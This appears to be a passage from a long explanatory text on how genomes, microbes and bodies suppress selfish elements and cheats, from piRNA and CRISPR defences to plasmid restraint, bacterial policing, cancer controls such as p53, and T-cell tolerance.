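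New distorters can arise before suppressors of them do, so some distortion remains on average. Let *θ* be the fraction of the genome that would benefit from a particular distortion. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion is approximately

*kθ*/(1 − *θ*).

Scott and West estimate *θ* at 0.04 for genes that would benefit from a female-biased sex ratio in human females. The average distortion is then about 4% of what an unopposed distorter would cause. Genome size and the overall mutation rate cancel out, because they speed up the appearance of both distorters and suppressors.

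The model explains why strong distortion should usually be brief, provided that suppression reduces fitness only slightly and the necessary mutations occur. It excludes transposons and drivers like the *t* haplotype, which benefit without changing a trait of the organism. Other genes would still benefit from suppressing *t*, but Presgraves and colleagues know of no established suppressor, although the haplotype has existed for well over a million years. *Ancient gene drives* calls the long survival of some drivers an evolutionary paradox. Most genes can benefit from suppression even if none of them acquires the mutation needed for it.

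One well-understood suppressor evolved from the driver it suppresses. In the fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, and more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters. Another gene, *Nmy*, is an altered copy of *Dox* on a different chromosome. Its RNA folds back on itself, and the cell cuts it into short pieces. Because these pieces come from a copy of *Dox*, the cell can use them to recognise and silence *Dox*, much as plants silence viral RNA.

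### Records of past transposons

Animals use the same principle on a larger scale against transposons, which make up about half of the human genome. Parts of the genome called piRNA clusters contain fragments of transposons that invaded in the past. The cell transcribes these clusters and cuts the RNA into piRNAs roughly 22 to 32 nucleotides long. Each piRNA binds to a PIWI protein and guides it to RNA with a complementary sequence. The protein can cut that RNA or help shut down the transposon that produced it. In a fly's germ cells (which give rise to eggs and sperm), the cut pieces can become new piRNAs, so an active transposon strengthens the response against itself.

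According to the "trap model", a new transposon enters this record by jumping into a cluster. Clusters make up about 3.5% of the genome of the fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. If insertions land at random, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 20 will hit a cluster, and a 97% chance that at least one of 100 will. The viral tRNA mimics in the previous section could evolve to resemble a host molecule more closely, but the copying that makes a transposon selfish also makes it more likely to enter the record. A transposon might still reduce this risk by favoring certain insertion sites. P elements prefer the start regions of active genes, and *Rapid evolution and conserved function of the piRNA pathway* suggests that this preference may help them avoid clusters.

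The P element is a transposon that entered *D. melanogaster* from a distantly related species and spread worldwide during the twentieth century. Laboratory strains collected earlier did not have it. In the 1970s, geneticists found that crossing wild males with laboratory females produced offspring with damaged chromosomes and high rates of sterility, a condition called hybrid dysgenesis. The reverse cross produced normal offspring. *piRNA-Guided Transposon Silencing and Response to Stress in Drosophila Germline* explains that wild mothers put piRNAs that silence the P element into their eggs, while laboratory mothers lack these piRNAs.

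Ågren and colleagues report that American populations evolved this silencing in less than 40 years. The P element has since also invaded *D. simulans*. In *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion*, Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt (2016) tested 631 strains collected over 27 years and found that the element had spread almost simultaneously across the regions they surveyed. Several strains already seem able to silence it.

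Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, released the P element into three laboratory populations of 250 flies and followed them for about 100 generations. In all three, the number of copies stopped rising after 35 to 40 generations.

| Population | Copies per genome at the plateau | piRNAs against the P element | Full-length copies near the end |
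|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20–26 | Abundant | 58% |
| 2 | About 7 | Almost none | 2% |
| 3 | About 20–26 | Abundant | 50% |

In the second population, most P elements had lost part of their sequence. These incomplete copies cannot make transposase, the enzyme that moves P elements, but they can use transposase from full-length copies, much as the short RNA parasites used their hosts' replicase. Some probably also produce a defective protein that blocks the working enzyme. Beaumont and colleagues conclude that the incomplete copies probably stopped the invasion. If so, these parasites limited the transposon without a piRNA defence that recognised it.

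The second population also fits the trap model poorly, because it had at least one P element in a piRNA cluster yet produced almost no piRNAs against it. Gebert, Neubert and colleagues (2021), in *Large Drosophila germline piRNA clusters are evolutionarily labile and dispensable*, deleted the three largest clusters active in the fly's germ cells and found that the flies could control transposons without them. Wierzbicki and Kofler (2023), in *The composition of piRNA clusters in Drosophila melanogaster deviates from expectations*, found that transposon families common outside the clusters were also common inside them, a correlation the trap model does not predict.

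A more flexible version of the model may be correct. *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity* (Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues, 2026) examines fly strains collected between 1930 and 1970, around the time the transposon *Tirant* invaded. Most of the resistant strains had a *Tirant* copy in the *flamenco* cluster. In others, *Tirant* had inserted backwards near the end of an ordinary gene. The cell then transcribed the gene and the reversed transposon together and made piRNAs from the resulting RNA. So a transposon can trigger piRNA immunity from many more places in the genome than the original model allowed.

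Matching by sequence can also cause false alarms. *Off-target piRNA gene silencing in Drosophila melanogaster* (Miller, Dorador and colleagues, 2023) describes piRNAs that silenced one of the fly's own genes until another transposon insertion restored the gene's expression.

### CRISPR in bacteria

Many bacteria store pieces of foreign DNA in a part of the genome called a CRISPR array. The pieces, or spacers, are usually about 30 to 40 nucleotides long and lie between copies of a short repeated sequence. When a virus or plasmid enters, two proteins, Cas1 and Cas2, can take a piece of its DNA and insert it at one end of the array. The array therefore keeps a rough record of the order of past invasions, and the cell's descendants inherit it. In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed that bacteria that survived a virus had acquired spacers matching it, and that removing the spacers removed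 the resistance.

To use the record, the cell transcribes the array and cuts the RNA into guides with one spacer each. A guide joins a cutting protein such as Cas9, which searches for matching DNA. The array itself contains a perfect match to every guide, but Cas9 cuts only where a short motif lies beside the match. For the most widely used version of Cas9, the motif is any nucleotide followed by two Gs. Cas1 and Cas2 preferentially take viral DNA that lies beside such a motif but leave the complete motif out of the array, so Cas9 does not cut the array. In some other CRISPR systems, the guides keep part of the repeat, and the system does not attack if that part also pairs with the target. piRNAs pose less danger to their own record because they guide the cutting of RNA, and the clusters are DNA.

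The check on the neighbouring sequence doesn't protect the rest of the chromosome, which contains many such motifs. If a cell stores a piece of its own DNA as a spacer, it may cut its chromosome and die. In *E. coli*, new spacers come mainly from broken DNA, and the chromosome has many sites that limit how much DNA the cell degrades after a break. Viruses and plasmids have fewer of these sites and so supply more of the spacers. This bias makes cells less likely to store their own DNA, and most of the self-derived spacers that still arise disappear from the population when the cells carrying them die.

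A virus can escape by changing a single nucleotide in the motif or in the part of the match closest to it. Storing several spacers makes escape harder. If one virus in 10 million carries a mutation that defeats a given spacer, only one in 100 trillion will defeat two independent spacers.

### Plasmids that restrain one another

Plasmids are small DNA molecules, usually circular, that copy themselves separately from a bacterium's chromosome. Some carry useful genes, such as those for antibiotic resistance, but each extra copy uses the cell's resources, and too many slow its growth. If there are too few, a daughter cell may receive none when the cell divides. If copies separate at random, a given daughter receives none once in 16 divisions when there are four copies, and about once in a million when there are 20.

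Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, modelled plasmids that cannot transfer themselves to other cells. Each plasmid has three traits that can evolve:

- its basic copying rate, which represents selfishness.
- "policing", the rate at which it makes an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell, itself included.
- "obedience", how strongly its own copying machinery binds the inhibitor.

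In real plasmids, the inhibitor is often a short-lived RNA, so its concentration rises and falls with the number of plasmid copies. Copying therefore slows when there are too many plasmids and speeds up when there are too few.

A plasmid can cheat by making plenty of replication inhibitor while barely responding to it. Selection within a cell favours such a plasmid because it copies itself more than its neighbours do, but cells with too many plasmids divide more slowly, so selection between cells opposes it. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues started simulations with plasmids that neither made the inhibitor nor responded to it. Both policing (making the inhibitor) and obedience (responding to it) evolved, and the cells came close to the copy number that was best for their growth. When the researchers mixed the evolved plasmids with selfish ones that ignored the inhibitor, the selfish ones disappeared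 in every case they examined.

High relatedness helps to explain this result. The plasmids in a cell descended from recent common ancestors and varied about a tenth as much within cells as between them. The inhibitor also corrects chance changes in copy number, so it is useful even among close relatives, where Frank's model might seem to predict little policing because there is little selfishness to suppress. Even identical plasmids cannot correct these changes by copying at a fixed low rate. Without the inhibitor, the copying rate that was best for the cell was very close to the rate that causes runaway copying.

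Making the inhibitor more burdensome to produce reduced policing but slightly increased obedience, and plasmids also evolved lower basic copying rates. Control became less accurate but did not collapse. Cheats don't have to be detected, because the inhibitor reaches obedient and disobedient plasmids alike, and cheats are removed because overloaded cells grow more slowly. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues expect control to be less accurate in plasmids that can move between cells, because these plasmids depend less on the success of any one host.

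### Organelles and the limits of uniparental inheritance

Mitochondria have their own DNA, and a variant that copies itself faster can spread within a cell even if it no longer helps to produce energy. Baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, and when a cell with some kinds of defective mitochondrial DNA mates with a normal cell, the defective DNA takes over in nearly all the offspring. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent, called uniparental inheritance, prevents such takeovers.

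The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* has two mating types with gametes of equal size. One passes on the mitochondria and the other the chloroplasts. The cell eliminates the organelles that are not passed on, using different mechanisms at different times for each kind. Ågren and colleagues suggest that each kind of organelle may have become selfish separately, and that suppression then evolved separately too. Other advantages may also have helped uniparental inheritance evolve.

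When only mothers pass on mitochondria, a new conflict arises, because a mitochondrial gene gains nothing from male reproduction. Suppose a plant with both male and female organs has on average one offspring through its seeds and one through its pollen. A mitochondrial mutation stops it from making pollen, and the saved resources raise its seed production by 10%. The mitochondria's reproductive success rises from 1 to 1.1, so the mutation spreads. But the success of the nuclear genes, which are passed on through both seeds and pollen, falls from 2 to 1.1.

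Such mutations cause male sterility in many plants, and nuclear genes called restorers have evolved that bring back pollen production. Many restorers encode proteins that bind to the RNA of a particular mitochondrial sterility gene and block its effect. Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent limits competition between the parents' mitochondria, but it also creates a conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes, which plants often resolve by detecting the sterility gene's RNA.

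In animals, mitochondria seem to cause less conflict of this kind, perhaps because they have so few genes left. But many insects carry *Wolbachia*, bacteria that also pass from mother to offspring inside the egg. In the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*, *Wolbachia* can kill so many male embryos that only a few percent of the population is male. Ågren and colleagues report that a nuclear gene can suppress this killing within a few generations.

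### Conflicts that appear only in crosses

Once a suppressor is common, the selfish gene it controls may have no visible effect. Crossing two populations can separate the gene from its suppressor and make its effect visible again. For example, male sterility is rare in natural populations of the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus*, but it appears when biologists cross the plant with its close relative *M. nasutus*. In *Drosophila Interspecific Hybrids Phenocopy piRNA-Pathway Mutants*, Kelleher, Edelman and Barbash (2012) found that transposons became active in hybrids of two fly species because the piRNA defence did not work properly.

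Biologists have therefore probably missed many selfish genes, but a driver that appears in a cross was not necessarily suppressed before. A driver that has spread to every member of a population has no competing alleles left, so it has no visible effect even without a suppressor. It drives again when its carriers mate with individuals from a population that lacks it. To show that suppression hid the driver, biologists have to find the suppressor and show that removing it restores drive.

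## Cheating among microbes and among the cells of a body

The simulated plasmids in the previous section restrained one another partly because those in the same cell were close relatives. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) tested the effect of relatedness in a living organism, the mould *Neurospora crassa*. The mould grows as a network of filaments and reproduces through spores. Filaments from neighbouring colonies can fuse, and nuclei then move through the shared network. A nucleus can cheat by getting more copies of itself into spores while contributing less to the growth that supports them.

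### High and low relatedness in a mould

The experimenters spread spores densely on a solid medium, let them grow for three or four days and used 1% of the new spores to start the next culture. Eight lines came from a strain that can fuse, so each culture became a single colony in which all the nuclei mixed. The other eight came from a mutant that cannot fuse, so each spore grew into a separate colony of identical nuclei.

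After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, the lines that could not fuse produced about as many spores as their ancestor. Production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, on average to a third of the ancestor's. Each of these eight lines contained at least one type that made few spores when grown alone. Most of these types increased their share when the experimenters mixed one part of them with nine parts of the ancestor, mainly because the ancestor made fewer spores in the mixture. Three evolved types, two of them cheats, had no significant advantage over a strain they could not fuse with.

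Every line descended from a single spore, so cheats could arise only by mutation. Fusion let them exploit growth that other nuclei had supported, whereas without fusion a mutant depended mostly on its own colony's growth. Nothing detected the cheats in either treatment, so this is evidence against the strong claim.

But the protection was incomplete. Three of the lines that could not fuse also contained low-yielding types, and the share of these types rose in all three during ten more transfers, in one case from 12% to 28%. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that such types may use enzymes or cell contents that leak from their neighbours. Wild *Neurospora* also has recognition genes. When colonies with different versions of these genes fuse, the fused cells die, which largely limits sharing to close relatives.

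Starting each generation from very few cells, a severe bottleneck, also raises relatedness, but it may not favour every cooperative trait. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, studied *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that hunts in groups and gathers into spore-filled mounds when it starves. Severe bottlenecks favoured growth and mound formation, but not predation or germination.

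### Cyanide and genes with several jobs

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the bacterium that shares siderophores, also releases enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. It produces most of them only in dense populations, through a system called quorum sensing. Each cell releases a signal molecule, and when enough has accumulated, a receptor called LasR switches on the genes for these enzymes and many others. When researchers grow the bacterium on the milk protein casein, mutants with a broken LasR soon appear and live on protein that other cells have digested. In many experiments the mutants stop spreading at around 20% of the population.

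In *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015) proposed that cooperators police cheating mutants with hydrogen cyanide, which could also poison the cells that make it. In *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*, Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) investigated how cooperators survive the cyanide.

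In their account, LasR activates a second receptor, RhlR, which switches on the genes for making cyanide. Cyanide blocks an enzyme needed for respiration, and harmful oxygen compounds build up. Cooperators respond by switching on *cioAB*, the genes for an alternative enzyme that cyanide does not block. This response also needs working quorum sensing, so LasR mutants remain vulnerable to cyanide. It took about 470 micromolar cyanide to kill half the normal bacteria and 60 micromolar to kill half the LasR mutants.

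When cheats started at 1% of the population, normal cooperators held them at about 20%. When the cooperators lacked a working *cioA* gene, cheats reached about 50% within three days, and after the fifth day too few cooperators remained to keep the culture going.

*Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019) came to the opposite conclusion. LasR mutants did equally well alongside normal cooperators and alongside cooperators that could not make cyanide. Cultures with the good air supply used in earlier experiments contained no detectable cyanide. Cyanide accumulated when there was less air, but it still did not harm the mutants. The mutants also grew as well as normal cells when the experimenters added 100 micromolar cyanide, because the cyanide switched on their resistance genes without quorum sensing.

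Smith and colleagues suggest another reason the cheats stop spreading. When cooperators make up 99% of a culture, they acquire most of the new beneficial mutations, which can offset the cheats' advantage. The two teams used different media and growth conditions, which may explain some of the disagreement. The length of the experiments probably doesn't explain it, because Smith and colleagues followed some cultures for three days, long enough for the difference reported by Yan and colleagues to appear.

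Later work has not settled the role of cyanide. *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing* (2025) still treats cyanide as a means of controlling LasR mutants. But *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2024) reports that, in a strain from a patient with cystic fibrosis, cooperators unable to make cyanide still outcompeted mutants lacking RhlR. *A toxin-mediated policing system in Bacillus optimizes division of labor* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a different bacterium that uses a toxin against cells that do not produce public goods.

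Even if the cyanide works as Yan and colleagues describe, no cell has to identify a cheat. The poison reaches every cell, and a cell that loses LasR loses the antidote along with the digestive enzymes. The driver genes of fission yeast use poison and antidote similarly, but their antidote protects a selfish gene.

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, can restrain cheats without any poison. LasR also controls an enzyme that lets a cell use the nutrient adenosine internally, so its neighbours get little of the benefit. *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Metabolic Incentives to Cooperate* (Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg, 2012) reports that adding adenosine to the medium kept LasR mutants from becoming common, since they could not use it effectively. Suppose a mutant grows 5% faster by making no digestive enzymes but loses 20% of its growth by not using adenosine. Its overall growth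 is 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times that of a cooperator.

Both controls would fail against a mutant that stopped releasing enzymes but kept LasR. *Challenging the paradigm* (2025) reports mutants of this kind in a clinical strain. They had no disabling mutation in the gene for LasR, and they grew better than laboratory mutants that lacked LasR. But they did not become very common or cause the population to collapse, so something else must have limited them.

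*Sharing the sandbox* (Bruger and Waters, 2015) questions how the link with adenosine evolved. If a lone cell could benefit from adenosine, it would do better to use it without waiting for high cell density. Bruger and Waters suggest that such links evolve only when using the private resource at high density is itself advantageous. They also describe a simpler protection for rhamnolipids, shared molecules that help the bacteria swarm across surfaces. *P. aeruginosa* makes these carbon-rich molecules only when it has more carbon than it can use with the available nitrogen, so a cell gains almost nothing by making none.

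### Matching proteins in slime moulds

When the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* starves, its cells gather, and about 20% of them die forming a stalk while the rest become spores. The cells carry two surface proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, encoded by neighbouring genes. TgrC1 on one cell binds to TgrB1 on another if the proteins come from matching versions of the genes, and this binding helps the cells develop together. The genes vary widely in nature, and *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (2017) found that this variation allows wild strains to identify compatible partners.

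*The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) describes experiments that mixed normal cells with cells whose TgrB1 had been altered. Cells with a permanently active version went disproportionately into the stalk, and their normal partners made about 24% more spores. Cells without TgrB1 mostly avoided the stalk and reduced their partners' spore production by 24%. They could exploit only partners with the same version of TgrC1.

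The cells without TgrB1 are cheats only in a limited sense. Alone, they made fewer than 200,000 spores. When the experimenters mixed them with an equal number of cells from the permanently active strain, they made about 1.4 million, but the other strain made 3.1 million. They started as half the cells and produced only 31% of the spores, so they were not cheats under the definition proposed by Jones and colleagues, which is based on relative fitness. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues describe the behaviour as partial cheating.

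The proteins test whether two cells belong to the same type but not whether either contributes to the stalk. This protects a strain from cheats of other types, but a cheat that arises by mutation within the strain still matches its victims. Recognition in effect raises relatedness within the group. *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* (2015) found that recognition operates while the cells are gathering, when cheating also takes place, and stops later.

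*Myxococcus* forms similar mounds, and in 2011 the biologists Pauline Manhes and Gregory Velicer reported that it can evolve resistance to a cheat. They let a cooperative strain evolve alongside a cheating strain that they prevented from evolving. The evolved cooperators outcompeted the cheat, which had outcompeted their ancestors, and their presence helped those ancestors when all three were together. The evolved cooperators also suppressed other cheats they had never encountered.

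The mechanism behind this apparent policing is unknown, as Khan (2024) notes in *The Limits of Our Explanation*. The evolved bacteria might poison cheats, withhold something from them or simply compete better with other strains. The last possibility has some support, because the evolved populations could also cheat on their own ancestor and made fewer spores when the cheat was absent.

### Whether cheats can help cooperation

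Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue in a preprint, *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, that cheats often promote cooperation. Their model contains groups that grow, split in two when full and sometimes die. Social individuals multiply slowly but make their group less likely to be the one that dies. Asocial individuals multiply up to four times as fast.

The result depends on how groups die. In the main version, the chance that some group dies in a given period stays the same regardless of how many groups exist. If one group dies in each period, a group's average risk is 10% when there are ten groups and 1% when there are a hundred. So a few slow-growing social groups may die out before they can multiply. Fast-growing asocial groups increase the total number of groups, which lowers each group's risk. Once the environment is full, the social groups displace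 the asocial ones.

Babajanyan and colleagues assume that the social trait changes which group dies without reducing the number of deaths. When they instead let the trait reduce a group's risk independently of the other groups, the social groups no longer needed asocial ones. They also assume that asocial individuals multiply equally fast whether or not social individuals are present, and much of their analysis uses groups of only one type, where asocial individuals have no cooperators to exploit. These asocial individuals grow fast and do not cooperate, but they are not cheats, because a cheat must gain from others' cooperation.

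A more detailed simulation of a biofilm, a layer of bacteria on a surface, comes closer to real cheating. Some cells make a sticky material that holds their neighbours in place, and cells that don't make it (non-producers) can use it too. A single non-producer founded a biofilm in 72 of 100 attempts, compared with 19 of 100 for a single producer. When a producer then arose by mutation in an established biofilm, its descendants took over in 99 of 100 runs. But the non-producers helped by founding the biofilm, before there was any sticky material to exploit.

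The model therefore shows that non-cooperators can prepare the way for cooperators when small populations are especially vulnerable, but not that exploitation helps. The parasitic RNAs that kept the hosts diverse in the long droplet experiment are a better example of cheats with a useful effect.

The model also predicts that cooperation can drive a population extinct. This happens when the environment can support a population of asocial groups but is too small for a lasting population of social ones, and the social groups displace the asocial ones anyway.

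### Cancer as cheating

In many animals, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm separate from the rest of the body early in development. A mutant liver cell therefore cannot pass its mutation to the animal's offspring, but its descendants can still kill the body. By common estimates, human cells divide around 10^16 times in a lifetime, with roughly one copying error per billion nucleotides, so any particular single-nucleotide change would occur about ten million times.

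In 2015 Athena Aktipis and colleagues described cancer as a breakdown of cooperation. In their account, the cells of a body limit their division, die when they should, share resources, divide labour and maintain their surroundings, and cancer cells break all these rules. In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (2021), Aktipis argues that cancer is literally cheating. She cites a study of tumours from more than 9,000 patients, in which mutations often affected genes that help regulate cooperation between cells. Cancer-like growths also occur in organisms as different as clams and cacti.

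The description fits well over the lifetime of one body, since a tumour cell's descendants multiply by using oxygen and nutrients that other cells help to supply. It fits less well over longer periods, because nearly all tumours die with their hosts. The known exceptions are a few contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. An ordinary tumour therefore has to evolve its adaptations from the beginning, unlike a virus, which can inherit adaptations that its ancestors evolved in earlier hosts.

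A mutant that outgrows its neighbours can also be harmless or even useful. By middle age, cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* occupy much of the normal lining of the human oesophagus. Yet these mutations are less common in oesophageal cancers than in the healthy tissue around them, and in mice, expanding mutant clones can displace small tumours. Fast spread alone therefore does not show that a cell lineage harms the body.

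Cancer cells may also cooperate with one another. According to Scientific American, clusters of tumour cells in the blood are 23 to 50 times as likely to start new tumours as single cells are. Other biologists describe cancer mainly as corrupted signalling between cells, a view that can explain both this cooperation and cheating.

The evolutionary view has led to a treatment called adaptive therapy. Doctors give only enough chemotherapy to keep a tumour small, so that drug-sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones. In early trials against aggressive prostate cancer, this controlled tumours for at least 34 months, compared with an average of about 13 under standard treatment. However, the reasoning behind the treatment depends on competition among tumour cells, not on seeing them as cheats.

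### Cells that stop themselves

In Ågren and colleagues' cancer model, cells can limit the harm caused by their own mutations. Hamilton's rule explains why such self-enforcement can evolve. A body cell outside the reproductive organs cannot pass on its genes directly, so it loses almost no offspring by dying. The eggs or sperm that its death protects carry the same genes, apart from new mutations.

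The protein p53, encoded by the gene *TP53*, is central to this response. In a healthy cell, another protein, MDM2, marks p53 for destruction and keeps its level low. When DNA breaks, enzymes modify p53 so that MDM2 can no longer control it. Its level rises, and p53 switches on genes that stop the cell from dividing and help repair the DNA. If the damage is too severe or lasts too long, p53 can activate genes that make the cell kill itself.

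p53 responds to damage or stress, which cells can suffer without becoming selfish. Radiation, for example, triggers it in many cells that would never have caused cancer. A stronger response therefore raises more false alarms. In a 2002 study, mice with an overactive form of p53 had fewer tumours but aged early. That year another team found that mice with an extra copy of the normal gene, under its usual controls, also resisted tumours but aged normally, so better control can reduce the harm from false alarms.

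A more serious weakness is that p53 is made by the cell it has to restrain, so a mutation in that cell can disable it. Roughly half of human cancers have mutations in *TP53*, the gene for p53. Damage to one of the gene's two copies can be enough to weaken the response, because p53 molecules work in groups of four. If half the p53 in a cell is faulty and the groups form at random, only (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, of the groups contain four normal molecules.

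Damaged stem cells can remove themselves from a tissue's stem cell supply by turning into specialised cells. Stem cells maintain a tissue by producing both more stem cells and specialised cells with a limited life. In mice, radiation can make the stem cells that supply pigment to hair turn into mature pigment cells. The hair goes grey, but the damaged stem cells stop renewing themselves. Emi Nishimura's group reported in 2025 that some carcinogens suppress this response, which lets damaged stem cells multiply.

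Other controls depend on neighbouring cells. In cell competition, a cell that could survive alone dies because the cells around it are fitter. Gines Morata and Pedro Ripoll discovered this in fruit flies in 1975 using slow-growing mutants. Cell competition can remove defective cells, but a cell may also win by becoming more aggressive, even if it is no better for the body. In 2004 two groups found that fly cells with extra Myc, a protein that promotes growth, caused their normal neighbours to die.

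Cells that line organs can also push a neighbour out of the tissue, a process called extrusion. In a laboratory layer of kidney cells, cells with an activated cancer gene called *Ras* left the layer when normal cells surrounded them, but stayed when all the cells carried the active gene. Extrusion therefore depends on the normal neighbours, which makes it closer to policing than to self-enforcement. It can fail dangerously if the cell leaves on the inner side of the layer and enters the tissue below.

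The structure of the intestine also suppresses cheating cells. Its stem cells sit at the bottom of small pits, and their descendants move upwards and fall off the surface within days. Most mutations that arise on the way up disappear with the cells that carry them. The immune system destroys some of the abnormal cells that remain.

### Signals that are toxic at both extremes

Omer Karin and Uri Alon pointed out in 2017 that these internal checks can miss a mutant whose only fault is misreading a signal. Beta cells in the pancreas release insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Suppose they multiply when glucose is above 5 millimoles per litre and die off when it is below that level. Extra cells release more insulin and bring glucose down, so the system settles at 5.

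Now suppose a mutant beta cell senses glucose as twice its true level. When glucose is at 5, it responds as if the level were 10, so it multiplies while normal cells only replace themselves. The extra insulin lowers glucose, and the normal cells die off. The mutants stop multiplying only when true glucose falls to 2.5, which is dangerously low.

Karin and Alon proposed that a biphasic response protects against many such mutants. In this arrangement, the signal harms cells when it is too high as well as when it is too low. A simple example is a net growth rate proportional to

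(*s* − 5)(15 − *s*),

where *s* is the glucose level that the cell perceives. Growth is positive between 5 and 15 and negative outside that range. When true glucose is 5, rare mutants fare as follows.

| How the mutant reads glucose | Perceived level | What happens to the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true level | 2.5 | It dies off |
| 1.5 times | 7.5 | It spreads |
| 2.5 times | 12.5 | It spreads |
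| 4 times | 20 | It dies off |

The mutant that most exaggerates the signal would have spread under the simple response, but now the exaggeration kills it, so no other cell has to identify it. To survive, it would need a second mutation that protects it from the toxic effect.

Mutants that only mildly overestimate glucose still escape this protection. Lowering the upper limit from 15 to 10 would remove the mutant that reads glucose as 2.5 times its true level, but not the one that reads it as 1.5 times. The protection also works only while mutants are rare. If mutants that read glucose as four times its true level somehow became the majority, they would bring true glucose down to 1.25, read it as 5 and survive, while the normal cells died.

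The upper limit makes the system fragile. If true glucose stays above 15 in this example, normal beta cells begin to die. The body then makes less insulin, so glucose rises further and kills more of them. Karin and Alon link this cycle to type 2 diabetes, in which prolonged high glucose damages beta cells. A lower limit would catch more mutants, but the collapse would also start closer to normal glucose levels.

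High glucose harms beta cells, but it is less certain that this response evolved to remove mutants, since the harm could be a by-product of overwork. Karin and Alon also apply their argument to neurons, which can die from overstimulation. The argument seems weaker for neurons, since most never divide and a mutant cannot take over by multiplying.

### Elephants and *TP53*

If self-enforcement limits cancer, animals with more cells should need more of it. An elephant can have about 70 times as many cells as a person. If the risk per cell were the same and a person had a 20% lifetime chance of cancer, an elephant's chance of avoiding it would be 0.8⁷⁰, or less than one in a million. Large animals get cancer far less often than that, a puzzle known as Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

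Elephants have 40 copies of *TP53*, 20 from each parent, while humans have two, one from each parent. In each set of 20, one is the original gene and the other 19 are retrogenes, which arose when cells copied the gene's RNA back into DNA. In 2015 a team led by Joshua Schiffman found that radiation killed about 15% of elephant white blood cells, compared with 7% of human ones. The team estimated that cancer causes about 5% of elephant deaths and 11 to 25% of human deaths.

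This fits the idea that extra copies strengthen self-enforcement, but it does not show that they cause the difference. Most of the retrogenes encode shortened proteins. One of these can kill cultured cancer cells by acting on their mitochondria, and laboratory work suggests that some escape control by MDM2. Nobody has tested whether an elephant without the extra copies develops more tumours. The zoologist Fritz Vollrath has proposed that the copies evolved instead to protect sperm production from heat, because elephants' testes remain inside the body.

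Two studies from 2025 cast doubt on Aktipis's 2021 statement that large, long-lived species have essentially the same cancer rates as smaller ones. One, by her colleague Carlo Maley and others, covered 292 vertebrate species and found that tumours become somewhat more common as body mass increases. The other, by George Butler and colleagues, rejected Peto's paradox for land vertebrates, although it found signs of better cancer control in lineages that had evolved large bodies quickly.

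Better DNA repair, like extra copies of *TP53*, can help protect a large body from cancer. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, but in experiments published in 2025 their cells needed no more cancer-causing mutations than human cells to become malignant. The whale cells were better at repairing broken DNA, which leaves fewer mutant cells for later controls to remove.

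## How the immune system recognises rogue cells

A mutant cell can disable its own p53, so animals also benefit from detectors outside the cell. In vertebrates, white blood cells called T cells do much of this detection. They recognise cancer cells less easily than bacteria because a cancer cell is made almost entirely of the same molecules as its healthy neighbours. If a mutation changes one amino acid in a protein, and T cells examine fragments nine amino acids long, at most nine of the protein's possible fragments contain the change. All the others also occur in healthy cells.

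### How T cells come to ignore healthy cells

Nearly every cell with a nucleus constantly breaks down some of the proteins it makes and displays fragments of them on its surface, held by MHC molecules. An infected cell also displays fragments of viral proteins, and a cancer cell may display altered fragments or unusual amounts of normal ones. Killer T cells move from cell to cell, and each carries many copies of one receptor that can bind certain combinations of fragment and MHC.

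Each developing T cell assembles its receptor gene by joining segments of DNA largely at random. This produces receptors for viruses that the animal has never met, but also receptors for its own proteins. The thymus, an organ above the heart, removes many of the T cells that could attack the animal's own tissues. Some thymus cells make proteins, such as insulin, that otherwise occur only in particular organs, and display fragments of them. Developing T cells that bind these fragments strongly usually die, though some become regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells.

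T cells that bind none of the body's fragments die too. *Adapting T Cell Receptor Ligand Discrimination Capability via LAT* reports that T cells still need weak contact with these fragments after they leave the thymus, and die rapidly without it. A healthy T cell must therefore respond to them enough to survive but not enough to attack.

A T cell that has never been active usually needs a second signal before it attacks. Specialised cells provide this signal by binding a protein called CD28 on the T cell, mainly after encountering microbes or damaged tissue. Without the second signal, a T cell that binds the protein fragment it recognises tends to become unresponsive. This reduces attacks on healthy tissue, but it can leave T cells unresponsive to a tumour that grows without much damage or inflammation.

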